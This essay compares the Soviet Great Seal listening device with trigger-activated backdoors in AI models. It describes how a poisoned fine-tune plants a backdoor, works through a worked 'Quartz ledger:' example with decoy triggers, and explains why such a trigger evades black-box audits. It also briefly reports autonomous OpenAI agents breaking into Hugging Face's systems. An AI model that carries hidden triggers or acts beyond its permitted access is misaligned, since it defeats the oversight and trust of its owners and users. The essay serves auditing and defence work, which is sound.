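# The Great Seal bug and hidden backdoors in AI models: what testing can find and what needs inspection

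## What a passive bug and a model backdoor have in common

The Great Seal bug was a Soviet listening device inside a carved wooden copy of the Great Seal of the United States. Soviet schoolchildren gave the carving to the US ambassador in Moscow, Averell Harriman, in 1945, and it hung in the ambassador's residence until American security staff found the device in September 1952. The bug had no battery and no wires. According to the CIA's *Compromise of the Great Seal*, Soviet operators outside the building "illuminated" it by aiming a radio beam at it, and the reflected beam carried the sound in the room. The bug was passive, meaning that it made no signal of its own, so no receiver could pick up a signal from it while the beam was off. *Cold War* (2021), by the National Security Agency (NSA), calls the bug "virtually impossible to detect" in that state.

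A backdoor in an AI model poses a similar problem. Someone who helped train the model has hidden a behaviour in it that appears only when the input meets a condition they chose. On other inputs the model works normally. To find out whether such a model is safe, people can test it by giving it inputs and judging the outputs, or inspect it by examining the numbers inside it. The open questions are how much testing can find, what needs inspection, and whether both methods miss some backdoors.

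A radio receiver found the Great Seal bug while it was active, and opening the carving confirmed the find. ASIS International's *A Trojan Seal* (2010), by a former chief technology officer of the State Department's security service, describes how the engineer Joseph Bezjian searched with detection equipment, heard the ambassador's voice on a receiver, followed the signal to the carving and only then broke it open. *The Great Seal Bug* (Reuvers and Simons, 2015) notes that the Soviets were beaming radio waves at the device at the time. These records contradict the popular story that taking the room apart worked where listening had failed. In Fraden's version, *The Thing* (2026), specialists strip the walls, tear up the floor and examine everything down to the inkwell before they turn to the carving. Neither version settles anything about AI, because the comparison is an analogy that has to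 be tested against what is known about models.

### How training puts a backdoor into a model

Most current AI models are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation that turns its input into numbers, multiplies and adds those numbers in a series of stages called layers, and turns the last set of numbers into an output. For a language model, the input is text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the output is a probability for every token that could come next. The model writes by picking a likely token, adding it to the text, and running the calculation again.

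A network's weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Its activations are the numbers it calculates along the way for a particular input. In the simplest case, a layer takes a list of activations x and returns f(Wx), where W is a table of weights and f is a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

Nobody sets the weights by hand. A training program starts from random ones, runs the model on a piece of text and computes a single number, the loss L, which is high when the model gave little probability to the token that really came next. Calculus then gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight w, and the program moves every weight a small step downhill:

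w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size. After many repetitions, the model predicts text well, but what it has learned is stored jointly in the weights, not in any single line of the resulting file. Reading a model is therefore very different from reading an ordinary computer program.

Fine-tuning is further training of a model on a smaller set of examples, usually to fit it for some task. It changes the weights very little. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that an ordinary fine-tune changed the weights by 0.06 to 0.11% of their overall size in the small models tested. A change of about that size is enough to install a backdoor, because training fits whatever pattern the examples contain, including one that somebody planted.

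Khilar's own example is a very simple backdoor. The model learns to answer questions about capital cities, many of which include an answer suggested by the user. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model should answer Lima. Khilar poisoned one in eight training examples by adding the phrase "Quartz ledger:" at the start and making the target answer agree with the user's suggestion, right or wrong. After training, the model still corrects a user who suggests Quito, but when "Quartz ledger:" precedes the same question, it answers Quito.

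The phrase is the trigger, and the misbehaviour it switches on is the payload. A trigger can also be a pattern or a whole situation, and in a model that writes software, the payload might be a security hole in the code it produces.

Two figures describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. Khilar measured a rate near 1.00 on 96 prompts, so the model followed the wrong suggestion practically every time. The other figure is accuracy without the trigger, which was about 0.88, also on 96 prompts. The model got roughly one ordinary question in eight wrong, but its accuracy would have been the same without the backdoor, so an owner who checked it would have had no reason to look further.

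A tester has almost no chance of guessing the phrase without some guidance. The model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens and "Quartz ledger:" takes up four of them, so there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ sequences of that length to try. Near misses may not help either. Khilar's training data also contained decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", which share a word with the trigger but come with correct answers. If the training worked, a tester who tried one of these decoys would see the model answer correctly.

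The backdoor is most like the bug in that neither, until triggered, produces even a faint output that a better instrument could amplify. The seal transmits nothing for a receiver to pick up without the beam. Similarly, asking the model ten thousand more questions about capitals without the phrase reveals nothing about what it does when the phrase is present.

The two cases also differ, in some ways to the auditor's advantage. Soviet operators could switch off the beam when they suspected a search. An auditor with a copy of a model can run it in private as often as the budget allows and type any phrase, but doesn't know which phrase is the trigger. The planter can partly offset the auditor's advantage by choosing a trigger that occurs in real use but not in tests. However, looking inside a model is much less informative than looking inside the seal was. The bug was a metal object in a hollow,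 and anyone who saw it could tell it was out of place. A backdoor consists of small changes to the same weights that produce the honest answers, and an auditor who opens the file sees hundreds of millions of unlabelled numbers.

### What an auditor may hold

An auditor here is anyone who examines a model for hidden faults, whether for its owner, its users or a government. What the auditor can look for depends on what the auditor has been able to get hold of:

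- Outputs only. The auditor sends inputs and reads what comes back, which makes the work a behavioural audit, or black-box testing. In the capital-city case the auditor can ask about every country and try any prefix that comes to mind.
- Activations. The auditor also records the intermediate numbers. These exist only while the model is processing some input, so an auditor who has never typed the trigger has recorded only the model's response to untriggered text.
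- Weights. These contain the backdoor whether or not anyone has ever typed the trigger, and an auditor who has them can run the model and get the activations too. Much depends on whether the auditor also has a reference model, a trusted copy or relative of the suspect. With the model from before fine-tuning, the auditor can subtract one set of weights from the other and see exactly what the fine-tuning changed. Without a reference, the planted change and everything else the model has learned come in one heap.
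- Training data. Poisoned examples in a case like Khilar's show the trigger in plain text, next to the behaviour it produces. With one example in eight affected, someone reading through that file would soon notice. Larger models learn from far more text than anyone can read.

The usual labels for these levels vary in meaning between papers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts full activations and weights as white-box access, and puts training data in a separate class, "outside-the-box", along with source code and internal documents. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) makes the same distinction. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), however, white-box access includes the training data, and grey-box access covers logs, system prompts and other records of a deployed model, but not its internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier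 AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses "grey-box" for limited access to internals, including activations. Two auditors who both report grey-box access may therefore have had only the outputs in common. Naming the material is safer, so "inspection" below means any examination of weights or activations.

Outside auditors usually get the least access. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes third-party access to the leading models as often limited to queries and dependent on the developer's discretion. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) explain that companies resist giving more because they fear exposing trade secrets and private information, and because queries alone can already let an outsider extract training data or imitate a model. They also describe a recent case in which autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of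 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The only outside investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices with seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure whether more access necessarily means a better audit. They trained small networks, called probes, to carry out simulated audits, and varied each probe's size, the number of queries it got and how many of the target model's layers it could access.

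How much access helped depended on the task. For estimating whether a classifier treats two groups differently, more queries and larger probes mattered more than access. Access to the internals was decisive for catching a developer who passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another. For detecting lies by language models, most of the benefit came from the first hidden layer the probe could see, and further access did not always help with kinds of lies absent from the probe's training. None of these tasks involves searching for a backdoor, so the figures do not apply to that search. But the experiment is evidence against assuming that a given increase in access is equally useful for every task.

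*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* says that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors. The capital-city example makes this easy to believe, but an unreliable method can still catch many backdoors, especially when the planter has been careless or the auditor has a hint about the trigger.

### Detection, recovery, removal and prevention

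"Finding" a backdoor can mean different things, and a method that succeeds at one can fail at another.

Detection means establishing whether a model has a backdoor. The result is a yes or no answer, or a score that an auditor converts into one by choosing a threshold. Researchers often grade such scores by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The false positive rate, the share of clean models that the detector wrongly flags, matters just as much in practice. Suppose one model in a thousand has a backdoor. A detector that catches every backdoored model but also flags 1% of clean ones will raise about ten false alarms for every backdoor it finds.

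Recovery means learning what the trigger is. It is harder than detection, but it also makes detection possible, since an auditor who has a candidate phrase can type it in and see what the model does. A detector may flag a model without identifying the trigger. Recovery also need not be exact. Khilar suggests that training a model on one trigger probably makes close variants work as well. In that case, there may be no single correct string to recover, and the most an auditor can expect to find is a phrase that sets off the payload.

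Removing a backdoor means changing the model so that the trigger no longer works while its ordinary abilities survive. Knowing the trigger does not guarantee success in removing the backdoor. Khilar's method identified the word "ledger" from the weights alone, yet when Khilar restored every weight the method had read to its value before fine-tuning, the attack success rate was still 0.97. Those weights held a trace of the trigger, but the model could carry out the payload without it. An owner can also remove a backdoor without detecting it, if retraining the model as a precaution happens to destroy it.

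Prevention means keeping the backdoor out, for instance by controlling who can add training examples or alter the weights. Nobody has to search the finished model, but the defender must control how it was made, which someone who downloads a model from a stranger cannot do.

The distinction between these aims matters most for negative results. A proof that no auditor can detect a certain backdoor in the weights also rules out recovering its trigger from them, because anyone who recovered the trigger would have detected the backdoor. The proof does not settle whether further training would destroy the backdoor, or whether better control of the training could have kept it out.

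## How the cavity device worked and when it was silent

The device inside the seal was a resonant cavity microphone, a small metal chamber in which radio waves of one frequency build up, much as one pitch builds up in a bottle when someone blows across its neck. Speech in the room shifted that frequency slightly, which changed how strongly the device reflected a radio beam.

The FBI examined the device in September 1952 and completed a technical report on 1 December, which stayed secret until 2019. Reuvers and Simons take the device's dimensions from that report. The body was a copper cylinder 24 mm across and 19.5 mm long, with polished silver plating inside, and the device weighed 31.4 grams. A metal diaphragm 6.35 micrometres thick closed the front. A post with a flat, mushroom-shaped head stood behind the diaphragm, and the makers could adjust the gap between them with a special tool.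 A nine-inch rod, the antenna, entered through an insulated hole in the side and ended near the post without touching it. Grooves in the post's head and small holes behind it let air escape so that it would not stop the diaphragm from moving.

The diaphragm's thickness and its distance from the post are less certain. The original diaphragm had torn, and the FBI had to replace it. *How Russian Spy Radios Work* (Pursglove, 1962), a magazine article based partly on State Department experts, gives a thickness of three thousandths of an inch, twelve times the FBI's figure. One early report put the gap between diaphragm and post at 0.23 mm, but the post was adjustable.

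### From a voice to a reflected wave

Sound reached the diaphragm through tiny holes in the wood under the eagle's beak and pushed it in and out. The diaphragm and the head of the post are two metal surfaces facing each other across a gap, so together they form a capacitor, a part that stores electric charge. Its capacitance, C, rises as the surfaces come closer together. The cavity also has an inductance, L, which opposes changes in the current flowing around its walls. The two quantities set the resonance, the frequency at which waves build up inside:

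f = 1 / (2π√(LC))

Pursglove gives L as a hundredth of a microhenry. C would then have to be about 0.88 picofarads (trillionths of a farad) for the device to resonate at 1700 MHz, the frequency in the FBI's briefings. When a sound wave pushes the diaphragm towards the post, C rises and f falls, and f rises again when the diaphragm springs back.

The formula treats the cavity as a simple circuit, which is only roughly accurate. In *Passive modulating component*, a patent filed in 1960 for a similar device, Zaleski (1975) notes that no simple formula predicts the resonance of such a cavity, and that the design took some trial and error. The formula is still a good guide to how the resonance changes with the gap. If nearly all the capacitance lies between diaphragm and post, cutting the gap to a quarter should quadruple C and halve f. In *Biodegradable Microwave Cavity Resonator*, Bathaei, Hashemizadeh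 and colleagues (2025) simulated a cavity with the bug's dimensions and found that narrowing the gap from 1.6 to 0.4 mm lowered the resonance from 2.4 to 1.2 GHz, which matches this estimate.

The last step needs the beam, which strikes the antenna and sends some of its energy down the rod into the cavity. The cavity absorbs much of that energy when the beam is near its resonant frequency, and sends more back out through the antenna when the beam is further from it. The beam stays at one frequency while the voice moves the resonant frequency up and down, so the reflected wave grows stronger and weaker in time with the voice. This is amplitude modulation, as in AM radio, and a receiver recovers the speech by following the changes in strength. Zaleski notes that the wave's phase, meaning the timing of its peaks, also shifts, and he usually preferred to detect that because it gave less noise.

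In *Au-delà des économies d'énergie*, Hemour, Barbot and colleagues (2024) describe a working replica they built in Bordeaux from the FBI's drawings. They aim a directional antenna at it, transmit a wave at a fixed frequency and record how the strength of the reflection changes. Tables, floor and walls reflect the wave far more strongly than the replica does, but their reflections are steady, so a computer program can filter them out and play what remains through a loudspeaker. Students have also made a crude version from a drinks can and kitchen foil. In the published test, they pressed the foil against the central rod and released it. This changed the reflection, but the test doesn't show that the can picks up speech.

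### How large the changes were

In 2013, before the FBI's report became public, the engineers Graham Brooker and Jairo Gomez used a computer model to calculate how much a voice would change the bug's reflection. The figures below are modelled values unless stated otherwise.

Normal conversation, at about 60 decibels, moves the air to and fro by about 10 nanometres either way, roughly a ten-thousandth of the width of a human hair. Brooker and Gomez assumed that so thin a diaphragm moves as far as the air does. In their model the resonance shifts by 2.82 MHz for every micrometre of change in the gap. Ten nanometres is 0.01 micrometres, so the shift is

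0.01 × 2.82 MHz ≈ 0.03 MHz, or 30 kHz

in each direction. The cavity responds to a band of frequencies, and the width of that band depends on its quality factor, Q, which is high when the cavity loses little energy. The model had a Q of 1911 at about 1800 MHz, giving a bandwidth B of

B = f / Q = 1800 / 1911 ≈ 0.94 MHz

A voice therefore moved the resonance by only about 3% of the bandwidth. With the beam exactly at the resonance, where the response curve is flat, so small a movement would have almost no effect. The operators had to set the beam slightly to one side, where the curve is steep. If δ is the distance between beam and resonance, the standard curve gives the strength of the response, as a fraction of its maximum, as

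1 / √(1 + (2δ/B)²)

Brooker and Gomez placed the beam 0.5 MHz from the resonance. Speech then moves this offset, δ, between 0.47 and 0.53 MHz, and the response varies between about 0.71 and 0.66 of its maximum. The larger value is 1.07 times the smaller, which they report as a modulation of 7%. They judged this small but easy to pick up with a receiver of the period. Quiet speech, at 45 decibels, would shift the resonance by only 5.5 kHz each way, varying the response by a little over 1%. They model the response as a peak. If the cavity mainly absorbs at resonance, the curve is a dip, but its slopes serve the same purpose.

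The 7% depends heavily on Q. On the steep part of the curve, the variation is roughly the resonance's full 60 kHz swing divided by the bandwidth. Pursglove reports a State Department estimate that Q was as high as 1,000, which would roughly halve the figure to 3.5%. Bathaei and colleagues measured a Q of 307 in a cavity that they 3D-printed in resin and coated with metal, which would give about 1% for the same swing. Their resin cavity probably loses more energy than one made of silvered copper, so 1% is likely an underestimate. They also measured a shift of about 2 MHz per micrometre, reasonably close to the modelled 2.82, although they moved the membrane in 20-micrometre steps rather than with sound.

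The model's geometry also differs from the original. Brooker and Gomez left out the openings that let air escape, and they used a cylinder 13 mm long, whereas the FBI found a cavity 17 mm deep.

Reuvers and Simons report a far higher measured modulation, about 50%, for a copy that the US Army's Signal Corps laboratories made from the FBI's drawings in 1952. The copy resonated at 1100 MHz, and its diaphragm sat only 25 micrometres from the post. The same movement changes the capacitance much more in so narrow a gap, so the result does not apply to the original. Nobody appears to have published a measured modulation for the Soviet device, but the FBI recorded that it was very sensitive and that the speech was of good quality.

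Even so, the device was probably unreliable. According to Pursglove, it worked well in free space in American tests, but a small piece of metal nearby, such as a watch or the nails in a shoe, could disrupt it. The CIA began a programme called EASYCHAIR in 1954 to develop similar bugs, and Reuvers and Simons write that its Dutch contractor did not produce a reliable, repeatable cavity until 1965.

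### Whether the reply came back at the beam's own frequency

Brooker and Gomez also argued that the bug returned its signal at a harmonic (a whole-number multiple) of the beam's frequency. They proposed a beam at about 600 MHz and a return signal at 1800 MHz. Soviet engineers would have found it easier to generate a powerful beam at the lower frequency, and the return signal would have been easy to separate from the beam.

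Their main reason was interference from other reflections. They pictured a transmitter 50 metres away whose beam covered the whole front of the ambassador's residence. They estimated that if the bug replied at the beam's own frequency, the building would reflect about a thousand times as much power as the bug. A receiver could probably cope with that ratio, but they thought moving leaves and vibrations in the house would make the large reflection fluctuate and mask the small variation caused by speech. A reply at three times the beam's frequency would avoid the problem, because walls and leaves produce almost no harmonics.

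But the bug would have had to produce the harmonics, and a clean metal cavity does not. Harmonics arise where current passes through something that does not conduct in proportion to the voltage, such as a semiconductor or a layer of oxide between two pieces of metal. Brooker and Gomez suggested that this could have happened at the joints where the diaphragm or the threaded back met the body. By their estimate, a 25-watt beam would have been enough if those joints converted more than a millionth of the incoming power into the third harmonic. A good diode converts about one part in 300, while carefully built broadcast antennas produce similar unwanted signals at about one part in 10¹⁶, so the bug's joints could have been above or below that threshold.

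Reuvers and Simons reject the theory. They read the FBI's report as confirming that the reflected signal had the same frequency as the beam, and they add that no designer could rely on an effect that depends on dirty or loose contacts. The antenna's length fits their account, because nine inches, corrected for the effect of the rod's ends, is one and a half wavelengths at between 1700 and 1800 MHz. The antenna therefore suited a beam at the cavity's own frequency. The operators would still have had to keep their transmitter from overloading their receiver. Reuvers and Simons suggest that they used separate directional antennas and canceled any signal that leaked between them with a sample of the outgoing beam.

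The Bordeaux replica weakens the argument from interference, because it works at one frequency despite much stronger reflections. Leaves also sway far more slowly than a voice vibrates, so a filter that removes steady reflections should remove most of the leaves' effect. But a replica facing an antenna in a laboratory is an easier case than a house across a street, and it does not prove that the Soviet arrangement worked the same way. The FBI's report is better evidence, because the FBI's laboratory had the actual device.

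Four years after the report's release, the review *Resonance phenomena in dielectric media* (Gidion, Aftab and colleagues, 2023) still gave the harmonic account. It describes a 600 MHz beam and an 1800 MHz reply, relying on Brooker and Gomez.

### What a detector could register

The device produced a useful signal only when a beam close to its resonance was on and there was sound in the room. If people spoke while the beam was off, the diaphragm still moved and shifted the resonance, but the device had no wave to reflect. When the beam was on in a quiet room, the device reflected a steady wave, indistinguishable from the reflection off a lamp or a picture hook.

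The beam also had to be strong enough. It spreads out on its way to the bug and the reflection spreads out on its way back, so the returning power falls with the fourth power of the distance. The FBI told government technicians in November 1952 that the device had worked in tests at 75 feet (23 metres). The same equipment would receive about 1/22 as much power at the 50 metres that Brooker and Gomez assumed. A wall weakens the wave in each direction. The Signal Corps tested its copy through a wall with a low-powered transmitter, but the wall was plywood. These figures suggest that the listening post was close to the house. The NSA says the transmitter was in a van parked outside. Reuvers and Simons think a nearby building is more likely, because a van would have attracted attention over seven years.

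An ordinary radio receiver could pick up nothing from the bug while the beam was off. When the beam was on, a receiver in the room could pick up the voice signal if it covered the right frequencies. The FBI laboratory's equipment was unsuitable above 400 MHz, so its staff had to borrow instruments for a day to find the bug's resonance. The crystal-video receiver that eventually found the bug accepts a wide range of frequencies at once, so its user did not have to know the right one.

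Some searchers used a receiver with a loudspeaker. If a bug is transmitting, it picks up sound from the loudspeaker and sends it back through the receiver, and the sound builds into a howl. The Great Seal bug could produce this feedback only while the radio beam was on, because without the beam it transmitted nothing.

Another approach is to look for the beam itself. The Soviets later built a detector of this kind into a briefcase, the Osobnjak 8, which responds to strong signals between 100 MHz and 12 GHz. It can give a warning even when nobody is speaking, but it does not show where the bug is, and it detects nothing once the operators switch the beam off.

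A searcher can also use a transmitter to supply the missing beam, and make a sound for the bug to pick up, as the Naval Research Laboratory's detection set did. This works whether or not the eavesdroppers are listening. The searcher does not know the bug's resonant frequency but can step through the possibilities. The FBI and the Naval Research Laboratory thought such bugs practical between 65 and 3000 MHz. Covering that range takes about 1,700 settings in steps of 1.7 MHz, the bandwidth of a cavity with a Q of 1,000 at 1700 MHz. An auditor cannot try every possible trigger phrase in the same way.

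A searcher who transmits a signal can still miss a bug by listening for the wrong response. Nonlinear junction detectors, a later type of instrument, send out a beam and pick up the harmonics that semiconductors produce, so they can find most electronic bugs even when the power is off. The seal contained no semiconductor. If Reuvers and Simons are right that it returned a signal only at the beam's own frequency, such a detector could have missed it, unless a corroded joint produced a harmonic.

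Methods that detect metal work whether or not the beam is on. A metal detector would react to the device's copper cylinder and nine-inch rod, but also to nails and hanging wire. An X-ray could show the shape of the cylinder and rod, and anyone who opened the carving could see them.

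## How searches missed the bug and how it was found

State Department engineers examined the carving twice in 1951, and security teams repeatedly searched American premises in Moscow before Joseph Bezjian found the bug in September 1952. Most of the searches used radio receivers, which could not detect the bug while the Soviets kept their beam off. A few used methods that work without the beam, so the beam being off does not explain why those searches failed.

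### Checks of the carving itself

Brooker and Gomez report that the seal was X-rayed, evidently without leading anyone to the bug. The evidence for this is thin, because Ken Stanley's article for ASIS International and the U.S. State Department's *History of the Bureau of Diplomatic Security* (2011) both describe the search without mentioning an X-ray. A good X-ray would have shown the bug's cylinder and rod, but a searcher could have missed them by X-raying the wrong part of the carving or doing so before the device was inside.

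The metal-detector checks are better documented. According to Stanley, State Department engineers went over the seal with a metal detector twice in 1951. The detector responded to the screws and studs on the back but to nothing in the middle. Stanley says it missed the bug because the bug was brass, which contains no iron. The State Department's history also attributes the failure to the lack of iron.

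This explanation is doubtful, because most metal detectors do not need iron. A coil carrying an alternating current produces a changing magnetic field, which drives currents in any metal nearby. Those currents produce a field of their own, and the detector picks it up. The currents flow mostly in a surface layer whose depth, δ, is

δ = √(ρ / πfμ)

where ρ is the metal's electrical resistivity, f is the detector's frequency and μ is a magnetic constant. At 1,000 cycles a second, typical of mine detectors of the 1940s, δ is about 2.1 mm in copper. The outer and inner diameters that Reuvers and Simons give for the cylinder, 24 and 19.7 mm, imply walls of about the same thickness. A copper tube of that size gives nearly as strong a response as a solid copper block. Brass conducts roughly a quarter as well as copper, but a brass tube would still have given most of that response.

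John Ford, Bezjian's chief, compared the bug's circumference to a quarter's in papers published in Murray's *The Great Seal Bug Part 2*. American quarters of the time were 90% silver and 10% copper, and metal detectors find such coins easily at close range. The bug's metal would have hidden it only from a magnetometer, which senses the disturbance that iron causes in a steady magnetic field. Neither Stanley nor the State Department says which instrument the engineers used.

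Distance is a more likely reason for the failure. Both the coil's field and the field returning from a small object weaken with roughly the cube of the distance, so doubling the distance cuts the signal to about 1/64. A detector designed for buried mines could miss a coin-sized object a few centimetres inside a carving, especially when the engineers could attribute any response they heard to nearby screws and studs.

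The seal may also not have held a microphone yet when the engineers searched. In an interview in ADST's *George Kennan, Containment and the Cold War*, a collection of diplomats' recollections, Richard Davies, a junior officer at the embassy from 1951 to 1953, recalled that the seal had been in the attic until George Kennan became ambassador in 1952. Davies guessed that someone had put the microphone in after Kennan hung the seal in the study. His account is hard to reconcile with other testimony. Walter Bedell Smith, the ambassador who followed Harriman, remembered the seal hanging in the study throughout his own time in Moscow, apart from about a week when a Russian handyman took it away to repair a crack.

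However, physical evidence suggests that the contents of the seal changed at some point. According to the State Department's history, Bezjian found two hollows in the carving. The smaller held the passive bug, and the FBI determined that the larger had once held an older, battery-powered device. The handyman's week would have been a good opportunity to swap the devices, but nobody knows when they were swapped. The passive bug may therefore have been on the wall for less than the seven years usually given, and may have survived fewer searches.

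### Voices on ordinary receivers

The British and US embassies learned by accident that the Soviets were using a device that embassy searches could not find. According to the State Department's history, a British officer using a radio receiver in the autumn of 1951 overheard two British diplomats talking in another room of their embassy. An American officer had the same experience at the US embassy. Stanley identifies him as Major Van Latham, a military attaché who heard the ambassador's voice while monitoring the radio in the embassy's main building.

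The suspicion may be older than that. Ford's papers in *The Great Seal Bug Part 2* date the mission to March 1951, when he and Bezjian took a train to Moscow with bags of electronic gear. They were sent to find the device the Soviets were using against the British, Canadian and American embassies. Ford wrote this many years later and may have misremembered the date, or there may have been more than one incident.

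The overheard voices were strong evidence that a room was bugged, but they did not show which object held the bug or what kind of bug it was. At least one of the British listeners was monitoring Soviet military aircraft, whose radios worked at frequencies far below 1700 MHz. A receiver can pick up a powerful beam even when tuned to another frequency, so the voices could still have come from a device like the one in the seal, or from a different kind of device.

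Stanley writes that an unnamed ally's air attaché overheard the naval attaché, and that a security team then tore the office down to its framing without finding anything. This was probably the British case, although Reuvers and Simons write that the air attaché was the person overheard. They add that Don Bailey, an engineer from Britain's Diplomatic Wireless Service, found no bug either, because the Soviets had evidently been warned and had switched it off. But Bailey did report strong radio signals at times when the device was working. From this the British inferred, roughly correctly, that the Soviets were experimenting with some kind of resonance device rather than an ordinary transmitter.

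Stripping the walls would find a bug built into them, but would miss one in an ornament that the searchers had already carried out of the room. In March 1953 the *Washington Evening Star* reported that a similar device had been found in the British ambassador's office, in the tail of a lion beside the British coat of arms. The newspaper is the only source for this. If the report was right, the Soviets had hidden a bug in a carved emblem in both places.

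Radio sweeps of American buildings also failed. Bezjian and Ford searched after the American officer overheard a conversation, found nothing and concluded that the Soviets had removed the device. Early in 1952 the embassy used Soviet workers to redecorate Spaso House, the ambassador's residence, for Kennan. Kennan thought this had given the workers a chance to put microphones in the walls. At his request, security teams came from Washington and Paris. They searched repeatedly and also found nothing.

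All this is consistent with a working bug and an operator who knew when to turn off the beam. The Soviets could easily have learned of searches from the Russian servants at Spaso House. One of them, a caretaker named Sergei, lived in the basement and, according to the State Department's history, had helped organise the bugging of the embassy since the 1930s. A sweep that the staff could see coming tested whether the Soviets would keep listening during a search, which they had no reason to do.

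### The staged dictation of September 1952

Bezjian returned to Moscow in September 1952 and searched the embassy's premises again, but found nothing. He suspected that the Soviets knew about the search, so he and Kennan worked out a different plan. Bezjian stayed in a guest room at Spaso House for about three days as an ordinary visitor, inviting people to dinner, playing bridge in the evenings and watching the household's routine. In Stanley's account, the embassy's personnel officer, Sam Janey, separately brought the detection equipment to the house in disguise, and he and Bezjian hid it in a safe.

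Kennan then called a secretary, Dorothy Hessman, into the study to take dictation. He read an old diplomatic dispatch that the State Department had already published in its *Foreign Relations of the United States* series, so it contained no secrets but would sound worth recording to an eavesdropper. The dictation gave the Soviets a reason to turn on the beam. It also helped Bezjian tell the bug's signal from a broadcast, because he could listen for a known voice reading a known text. Similarly, a tester who suspects that an AI model misbehaves only in real use has to make the test resemble the situation that whoever planted the backdoor had in mind.

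While Kennan dictated, Bezjian and Janey carried the equipment up to the attic. Almost as soon as it warmed up, Bezjian heard Kennan's voice and Hessman's typewriter. Janey took a note down to the ambassador and whispered to him to "keep on, keep on."

Bezjian came down to the study with the receiver strapped to his chest. He shortened its antenna to make it less sensitive, because at close range a sensitive receiver picks up a strong signal everywhere in a room. Using the meter and headphones, he traced the signal to the rear left corner, where a table held many small objects, including a Zenith radio. Janey removed them one at a time as Bezjian pointed, but the signal did not change.

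The seal hung above the table. Bezjian first suspected that it covered something in the wall, took it down and laid it on an armchair in the middle of the room. The signal dropped out and came back. The plaster behind the seal looked and felt smooth. Bezjian moved the receiver back and forth over the carving and found that the signal came from behind the eagle's head. The signal disappeared again when Bezjian accidentally bumped the seal, returned a few moments later and then stopped for good.

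Reuvers and Simons write that losing the signal when the seal came off the wall made Bezjian realise that someone outside was switching the device on and off. But turning the seal also turned its antenna relative to the beam, which could have caused the brief interruptions without any action by an operator. The operators are a more likely cause of the final silence, since they must have heard the search. Damage could also have caused that silence, because the FBI later found the diaphragm torn, though opening the carving may have torn it.

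Kennan asked whether they could leave the bug in place and feed the Soviets false information. Bezjian replied that the operator undoubtedly knew about the search by then, and that the device was worth more to the Americans in a laboratory. Fearing a booby trap, he sent the others out of the room. He found a seam in the edge of the carving and cracked it open with a mason's hammer. The front and back came apart, and the bug was inside.

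Bezjian and Janey then demolished the wall where the seal had hung. By three in the morning they had found no cables, power source or other device. Bezjian slept with the bug under his pillow. It went by diplomatic pouch to Paris and then to Washington, where the FBI's laboratory examined it.

Stanley and the State Department's history date the discovery to 12 September, but Reuvers and Simons argue for 10 September because an internal FBI memo of 11 September already discussed it. The FBI has not released that memo, and they cite it through a later document. Even so, a dated reference from the same month is better evidence than accounts written more than fifty years later, so 12 September is probably wrong.

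The accounts also differ on the receiver. Reuvers and Simons say that Bezjian used a crystal-video receiver, which has no tuning. Such a receiver is less sensitive than a tuned one, but this matters little when a strong beam is aimed at the house. Stanley describes Bezjian spinning a dial until the voice came through, which suggests a tunable receiver, although the dial could have controlled the volume. Bezjian found the signal quickly, which fits an untuned receiver better, since a tuned one would first have had to reach the right frequency.

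The CIA accurately credits the discovery to "a thorough technical surveillance sweep", but the earlier sweeps may have been just as thorough. This time, the Soviets did not know about the sweep and had something to listen to. The sources do not specify which receivers the earlier teams used, so a better instrument may also have helped. The receiver had already located the bug to within a few centimetres, and the hammer only confirmed the location. The men also searched the wall that night and found nothing.

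### The Navy's detection set

President Truman ordered the Naval Research Laboratory to develop equipment for finding more bugs of this kind. The laboratory delivered a first set to the State Department on 3 October 1952, less than a month after the discovery. Reuvers and Simons list its three parts:

- A transmitter to supply the beam. It consisted of three separate units, covering 65 to 500 MHz, 250 to 900 MHz and 1000 to 3000 MHz.
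- A tone generator, to give a hidden microphone a sound to pick up.
- A specially developed receiver, to find the tone in whatever the room reflected.

The units as listed leave a gap between 900 and 1000 MHz. The search would have missed a bug that resonated in that gap, unless one of the units could operate beyond its nominal limits.

Searchers who used all three parts of the set did not have to wait for the Soviets' beam, but anyone listening would hear the tone or notice the transmitter and know that a search was under way. The Soviets could then stop using their other bugs or remove them, and the Americans would lose the chance to feed false information through them. Searchers who used only the receiver did not reveal the search, but they could find a bug only while the Soviets were using it. The FBI and the Naval Research Laboratory considered this the better practice.

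Their preference makes sense for a building under constant surveillance, where a secret search may be possible only once, but it makes a negative result much weaker. A search with the full set that finds nothing rules out working cavity bugs in the part of the room and the frequencies it covered. But the receiver alone could miss a working bug if the Soviets weren't listening that day. Bezjian's dictation was a way to make that less likely without turning on a transmitter.

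Few people could use the full set at first. The Naval Research Laboratory was not equipped to manufacture it, so the Atomic Energy Commission was to make it instead, but even getting a price from the commission was hard. In December 1952 the FBI could not find the money for the transmitters, but it had to reconsider early in 1953, when the White House asked for a search of its rooms.

A covering letter to the FBI's technical report, on the NSA's website, lists the Naval Research Laboratory's description of the receiver as an enclosure. The FBI also warned that a successful search for this type of device did not rule out other types. This proved true in Moscow. The State Department sent detection equipment there, and according to Stanley, diligent searches found no more cavity bugs. Stanley thinks the Soviets had probably removed any others once Bezjian found the first.

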